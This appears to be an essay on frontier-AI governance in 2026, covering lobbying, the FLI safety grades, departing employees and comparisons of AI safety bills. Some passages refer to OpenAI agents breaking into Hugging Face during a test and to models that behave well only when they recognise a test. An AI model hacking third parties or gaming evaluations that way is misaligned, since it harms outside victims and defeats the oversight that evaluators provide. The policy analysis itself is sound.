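The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million on his primary, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. Bores lost, although Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said Leading the Future wanted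 to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out on AI safety", according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

The AI groups then changed tactics, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributes the change to a bipartisan voter backlash. Brockman backed out of a further $25 million donation in September. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 won, but many of the winners held safe seats. Public First backed 17 and 10 won, including those who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado.

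Anthropic's support for stricter rules is more surprising, since those rules would apply to Anthropic. One possible reason, based on the race models, is that a law would slow its rivals as well. Such a law might also suit Anthropic because it already does much of what the law would require.

### How the developers compare

The episodes above mostly concern OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because they publish the most. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers more developers. For the July edition, seven experts in AI and its governance graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a company survey. Grades run from A+ (4.3) to F.

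| Developer | Overall | Score | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |

The reviewers' comments are more informative than the grades. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but the company had enforced an agreement that stopped a person from criticising the company. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. Z.ai had published no safety framework and left the matter to the Chinese government, although its chief executive had signed a statement calling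 for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

The index has several weaknesses. The reviewers chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so nobody can check whether a small gap, such as the one between Anthropic and OpenAI, is meaningful. Many of the indicators reward disclosure, which helps a company that writes good documents whether or not it follows them. xAI's low score may partly reflect its failure to answer the survey. Mistral, the French developer that came last, told AFP that the method did not suit its approach to developing models. The institute is also an advocate, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute organised.

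The evidence also stops at 3 June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's pauses and the release of Astra. A new edition could change the order of the top companies, but it is less likely to close the gap between Anthropic and xAI. That gap exists even though the two compete for many of the same customers and investors, so companies under similar competitive pressure evidently still have some choice about how careful to be.

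### Employees who left and employees who stayed

Employees see decisions that outside graders can't. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes his post as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". He accused both of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

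The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied that he was surprised Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". If Coxon had been at Anthropic for only six weeks, nearly all his experience was at OpenAI, which weakens his testimony about Anthropic's decisions. It doesn't weaken his account of the race between the two companies, since he had worked at both. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares, which would make his sincerity more credible, though he could still be mistaken.

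Others had left before him. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned earlier in the year with a public warning. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though he thought this could cost him about $2 million in shares. The threat of losing that much money discourages departing employees from criticising a company, so both the company and the public will hear less criticism.

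The employees interviewed by Palisade Research disagree about what their companies are free to do. According to SMARTmania, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that developers exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination and that they could stop unilaterally. He is right about short pauses. No law or contract requires a developer to train a more powerful model next month, and both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training in 2026 without an agreement. A pause of years would be harder to sustain, because investors and staff could leave long before it ended.

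Neel Nanda calls his own estimate of the chance of extinction "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, but he remains at Google DeepMind. He told Palisade that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI needs real government oversight. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. He can't make that trade on his own, because giving up his shares would not slow the company down. Statements like his show that some employees care more about safety than about money, but one employee's preferences have little effect on what the company does.

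### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think that the companies' warnings of doom are themselves a way to make money. Alexander separates three versions of this charge:

- The warnings advertise the product, since an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough for office work.
- They distract the public from present harms such as plagiarism.
- They prepare for regulatory capture, in which the government trusts only a few large companies with a dangerous technology and shuts out everyone else.

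In a reply published in October 2026, he says all three are clearly false. He argues that independent experts are just as worried as the companies, and that the leaders were giving the same warnings before they had anything to sell. He adds that the supposed plots would be very stupid.

The second of these arguments is strong for Amodei. He took part in a debate about the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry, and Alexander found a 62-page record of it. In a 2017 interview, while working at OpenAI, Amodei was already worried about an arms race in which companies neglect safety, and he hoped to make them cooperate, which is close to what he proposed in September 2026. Elon Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014, nine years before he founded xAI. The argument is weaker for Altman, whose best-known early warnings date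 from 2015, the year he helped to found OpenAI.

The warnings also vary between developers and over time. If talk of extinction sold AI, as the advertising theory holds, every developer should use it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that the biggest risk could be missing out, and Mark Zuckerberg has described deception by AI as a longer-term, theoretical risk. As OpenAI's sales grew quickly, Altman went from warning of "lights out for all of us" in 2023 to writing in 2025 that the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable".

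Anthropic's opponents have also used its warnings against it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank cited the company's statements about the dangers of frontier AI when it supported the Pentagon in court. This supports Alexander's point that the plot would be stupid, though companies sometimes run stupid campaigns. The warnings did not, however, put investors off Anthropic's record share offering.

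Hindustan Times reported that in September some sceptics suggested the calls to slow down gave OpenAI and Anthropic cover to postpone their share offerings for financial reasons. That theory predicted delays, but Anthropic listed its shares two months later.

Regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. Alexander's first two arguments show that many of those giving warnings are sincere, but sincere people can still prefer rules that suit their company. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI's president helped to fund the network that opposes strict regulation, which is hard to reconcile with seeking protection through regulation. Anthropic helped to fund the other side, but the rules it proposed in June would exempt small start-ups and apply to Anthropic and its few closest rivals. Those rules could still help Anthropic if its rivals found them more expensive to follow.

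## What laws require and what they leave out

Developers took most of their 2026 precautions voluntarily and decided for themselves when to stop. A legislature can take some of those decisions away by requiring developers to publish their safety plans, submit to outside audits, halt a model on a government's order, pay for the harm they cause, or slow down. These requirements change different incentives, and a developer could comply with any of them without becoming much safer.

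### Publishing a safety plan

American laws on frontier AI so far mostly require disclosure. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who report a catastrophic danger. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks these rules.

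*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind the law. Officials don't yet know enough to write detailed rules, and the companies have most of the expertise, so California lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence that officials can check. One of Ziosi's twelve co-authors has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI.

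California's SB 53 punishes developers for breaking their own published frameworks, but not for writing weak ones. A developer that runs 90 of the 100 tests it promised breaks the law, while one that promises and runs only ten complies, which gives developers a reason to promise less. Publication makes it harder to drop a promise quietly, and a developer that changes its framework must publish its reasons, but California can't reject them.

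New York's legislature initially voted to forbid the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with SB 53's wording in December 2025, according to Transformer's *We’re in the dumbest timeline*. The final law does not include the ban.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, regardless of what the developers have promised. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act's main gap is that it generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so an accident during training, like several in 2026, could fall outside it.

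| Law | Main duties of the largest developers | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo an independent compliance audit every year | Audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

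California enacted several more AI safety laws in autumn 2026, but each company still sets its own safety standards, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) sent the Senate a coalition letter asking for the government to set binding standards instead. Companies would then no longer gain an advantage by promising little, but officials would need to know what a good standard is.

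### How large the fines are

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

Two bills in Congress would impose daily penalties. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists those in the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists those in the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown.

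| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 8 minutes, then 24 |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, or €15 million if that is more | 11 days |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | $1 million a day per violation | 8 minutes for each day |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | $10 million a day per violation | 79 minutes for each day |
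| AI Kill Switch Act | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | 16 minutes or 2.6 hours for each day |

Suppose again that a new model would earn $10 billion a year, or $27 million a day. A developer that skipped 25 days of promised testing would gain nearly $700 million in sales. California could fine it $1 million for each violation, so the fine alone gives it almost no reason to wait.

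The European fine would be about $2 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate. It would outweigh the $700 million if the chance of paying it were above about 35%. But the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, so a company growing very fast would pay much less than 3% of its current turnover.

Even a fine of $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order is less than this model's daily sales, though it might exceed the daily profit. The FRONTIER Act would also make wilful defiance of an emergency order a crime, which is probably a stronger deterrent for the people who decide whether to comply. Besides any fine, a finding that a company broke a safety law would help victims in court and might worry business customers.

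### Audits

A compliance audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework. Illinois will require one every year from 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The requirement gives developers a good reason to do what they promised, but a developer that follows a weak framework will still pass.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act also requires each of the largest developers to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether the developer's safeguards are good enough and whether the developer follows them. The organization can see unredacted records at any time. FAI, a technology think tank, prefers this to writing technical standards into law because the best practices keep changing.

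Under the July version, safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In Jones's economic calculation, benefits could outweigh a one-in-three chance of extinction if people were not very averse to risk. An evaluator who applied the standard honestly could therefore approve a model that most of the public would reject.

Anthropic's draft federal bill would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This condition rules out bonuses for good results, but a developer unhappy with its results could still hire a different evaluator the next year. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that evaluators could certify themselves.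 He quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, who expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

Good evidence from another industry supports this worry. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with the pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

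A regulator could collect fees from the developers, put them in a fund and assign the evaluators, without doing the auditing itself. But with only about five developers and few evaluators, random assignment would be less random than it was in Gujarat. The July FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report each year on whether evaluators are independent of the industry. Those reports might reveal a lack of independence but would not fix it.

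The SAFE AI Act, a draft from three members of the House, avoids the payment problem by putting government evaluators inside the companies. It would probably be hard to staff, because the government would have to recruit people whom the developers can pay far more. In the private sector too, Wiblin writes, there aren't yet enough qualified independent evaluators to audit every developer in depth.

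Evaluating models is also getting harder. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told AP (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026) that it is becoming more difficult to understand why models do what they do. A developer could give an evaluator everything the law requires and still receive a report that finds no problems with a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

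### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also relies on auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force, a body set up to deal with superintelligence, gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

The accord's deadline for hiring an auditor is much earlier than any American statute requires, and speed is the main advantage of a voluntary agreement. But a developer can meet that deadline before its auditor has examined anything. The accord also gives auditors no power to stop the release of a model they find dangerous. AP notes that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry.

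The accord might still have some legal effect. American consumer protection law forbids companies from deceiving the public, so a developer that signed the accord and announced an audit but never held one could face legal action, though one that held a superficial audit probably would not.

### Who can stop a model

The power to block a model affects a developer's incentives more than a fine does, because the developer earns nothing from a blocked model. SB 53 does not give California this power. The bills in Congress would create it, but they differ in what happens when nobody is sure whether a model is safe.

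Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer can release its model unless the government acts. An evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for another 90 days on a full one. Extending the suspension further requires a fresh finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order. After the hearing, the developer can go to court.

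Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would instead require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

A law's default rule determines who loses when a model's safety is uncertain. If a model can stay on the market until an official proves it dangerous, its developer benefits from not looking too hard for dangers. A developer that must prove its model safe before releasing it loses money every day the evidence is missing, so it has a strong reason to produce some. That evidence could still be poor, because the developer can run many tests and submit only the ones that went well, so a regulator would need to see all of them.

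Anthropic's October draft would make it hardest to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal judge, who would decide every question without deferring to officials or evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, quoted by Hashim, objects that the draft does not also require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. According to Baker Botts, all other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend a model on these grounds.

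After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic has some reason to fear officials. Officials who can block a model could use that power to punish a company for political reasons as easily as to stop a dangerous model. But the July FRONTIER Act already deals with much of this through time limits, a hearing and court review. It would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Requiring officials to go to a judge first would protect Anthropic slightly more, but it would leave a dangerous model running during the court case.

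A law's definitions can matter more than the power it grants. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. But according to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside "structured testing". The break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. The SAFE draft is better on this point because it would have evaluators test models before a company uses them internally as well as before release.

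### Making developers pay

The SAFE draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. That should help future victims of attacks like the one on Hugging Face, who would otherwise probably have to argue that the developer was careless. The rule seems to fit loss of control much better than misuse, since a model that helps a terrorist does what its user intended.

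Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two narrower bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents. Wiblin reports that California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI under existing law over the Hugging Face attacks.

Under any of these, a company still couldn't pay more than it has, so they would add little to the incentive to prevent a pandemic. A developer could also reduce its liability without reducing the danger, for example by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets.

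Personal penalties don't depend on the company's wealth. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed that executives of AI companies sign safety certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). But perjury requires a statement the signer knows to be false, so an executive could avoid liability by not asking about safety problems. The rule would work better if someone independent had to report those problems in writing before the executive signed.

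### Limits on speed

The tools above leave the prize for arriving first as large as ever, whereas a limit on speed makes rivals slow down too.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE draft the first bill to do this directly. It would allow CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to make developers set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources that go into them. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

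A more specific recommendation from California's government would have developers report every quarter how they divide their computing power, and would let the state cap the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. Wiblin warns that the law would have to define "AI research" tightly enough that companies can't relabel it. Also, if the cap is 5% and a developer doubles its total computing power, the amount it can use for automated research doubles too, so the state would have to keep lowering the percentage or set the cap as an absolute amount.

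On 30 November, Dario Amodei published an outline for legislation that included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* also lists evaluators with "employee-like access" and government power to block unsafe models among his proposals. These proposals are much tougher than Anthropic's draft from six weeks earlier, as Hashim described it, and some of the change may be a response to the criticism.

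A fixed wait has little effect at today's speed but a much larger one if development accelerates. If a new generation of models takes six months to build, a 90-day wait makes it nine. If AI cut the six months to one, the same wait would make it four. However fast research became, there could be no more than about four generations a year. That limit rules out the simple model of an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement keeps coming sooner than the last.

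A developer could avoid a required wait between model generations by calling the new model an update. It could also make larger improvements within each generation, or let the model help with work that the law doesn't count as building a successor. Whoever enforces the wait would need someone inside the company who can recognize when this is happening.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. Their proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

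### Four federal texts

| Text | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary | Keeps stronger ones |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The regulator, by refusing approval | Keeps stronger ones |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | The Commerce Department | Keeps stronger ones |
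| Anthropic's October draft | Registered evaluators, who can certify themselves | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Overrides those on frontier AI |

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE draft the strongest of the three congressional bills. It is also the only one with formal support from both parties, through the Republican Celeste Maloy. The revised FRONTIER Act requires the least and has no binding federal safety standards. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement.

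The last column changed a lot in 2026. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told a panel that conflicting state rules are a particular burden on smaller businesses and may drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is a reasonable point about consumer rules that do conflict, but it is weaker for frontier safety, where New York largely copied California and the rules cover only a few very rich companies.

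Overriding state laws is most harmful when the federal law can't adapt. Hashim points out that Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. He credits the draft with good provisions on company security and on handling escaped models and automated research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs has since said that the draft's language on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

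### Would the rules protect the incumbents?

Strict rules can favour large companies, which can spread the cost of complying over far more revenue than a start-up can. The bills mostly address this by exempting small developers. Under the July FRONTIER Act, only a company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation. Representative Scott Franklin, who supports the bill, said it covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte.

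This is a fairly good answer to the charge of capture, but it leaves a gap in safety. A start-up could raise $20 billion, spend it all on a system that improves itself and, with no revenue, still be in the bill's lowest tier, which requires no audits. Anthropic's June framework would cover such a company if it trained very large models, because a large enough research budget qualifies a developer even without revenue. The July bill also lets officials raise its thresholds but apparently not lower them, although developers are learning to train equally capable models with less computing power.

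Companies also fear that audits and data-sharing could expose their trade secrets. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported this objection about an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act. An evaluator who sees every developer's methods could leak them by accident or take them to a new job. Financial auditors and drug regulators handle similar secrets under confidentiality rules. The July bill would let developers redact what they publish, but not what they show the evaluator.

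### Benefits lost to delay

Rules also delay useful products, perhaps including medicines. Officials may be too cautious, because the public blames them for allowing a disaster but rarely for delaying a cure.

Most of the duties above needn't cause much delay. A developer can publish a framework or report an accident without stopping work. A compulsory wait would delay the work, but its harm is easy to compare with its benefit. Even on Bostrom's most generous assumption about the deaths superintelligence would prevent, a 90-day wait would save lives overall if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.19 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is one in a million should oppose the wait, but few of the researchers in Grace's surveys put the risk that low.

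### Starting in time

Late start dates are a more serious problem. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE draft would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. If Congress passed it in July 2027, evaluators would start work in January 2029. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Even if that forecast is a year too early, the evaluators would start work after the period that matters most.

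Congress may not pass it. President Trump opposes binding rules, and Wiblin notes that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives in January. Even if every Democrat voted for it, an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks Congress could attach some AI measures to spending or defence bills, which are hard for a president to veto.

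California can move faster because its governor and legislature broadly agree. Besides the cap on computing power, its government has recommended that the state:

- order emergency shutdowns that take effect at once
- set minimum safety standards
- license independent evaluators
- cut the deadline for most incident reports from 15 days to two.

Companies would have to prove they comply, and a court could stop further development until they did. The legislature hasn't yet voted on any of this. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, welcomed most of the plan but did not mention the cap.

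A law that California passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Legislators can make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote in both houses, but they might have to weaken it to win the votes. The governor can also call a special session, where a simple majority is enough and the law takes effect about three months after the session ends. Wiblin expects companies to challenge strong rules in court, arguing that they violate free speech and due process and regulate activity outside California. A judge could suspend the rules during the case.

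### Developers abroad

A law can apply to developers based elsewhere if they do business where it is in force. The EU's rules apply to American companies that sell models in Europe, and California's can apply to companies based outside the state. A developer can avoid these rules by leaving the market, but few would give up their customers in California or the EU.

The laws have much less effect on a developer with no local business. A Chinese laboratory can publish a model's weights, and an American can download them without a sale taking place. A court in Sacramento could impose a fine but would have little chance of collecting it. Limits on American developers could then give foreign ones time to catch up.

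There are two partial replies. American developers still lead, so rules that bind only them cover the most dangerous models for as long as the lead lasts. A law can also protect the lead. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing American models' weights, and notes that nobody in Congress likes this. A law that made developers secure their weights before training anything more powerful would slow American companies for a while, but it would also keep foreign rivals from catching up by stealing those weights.
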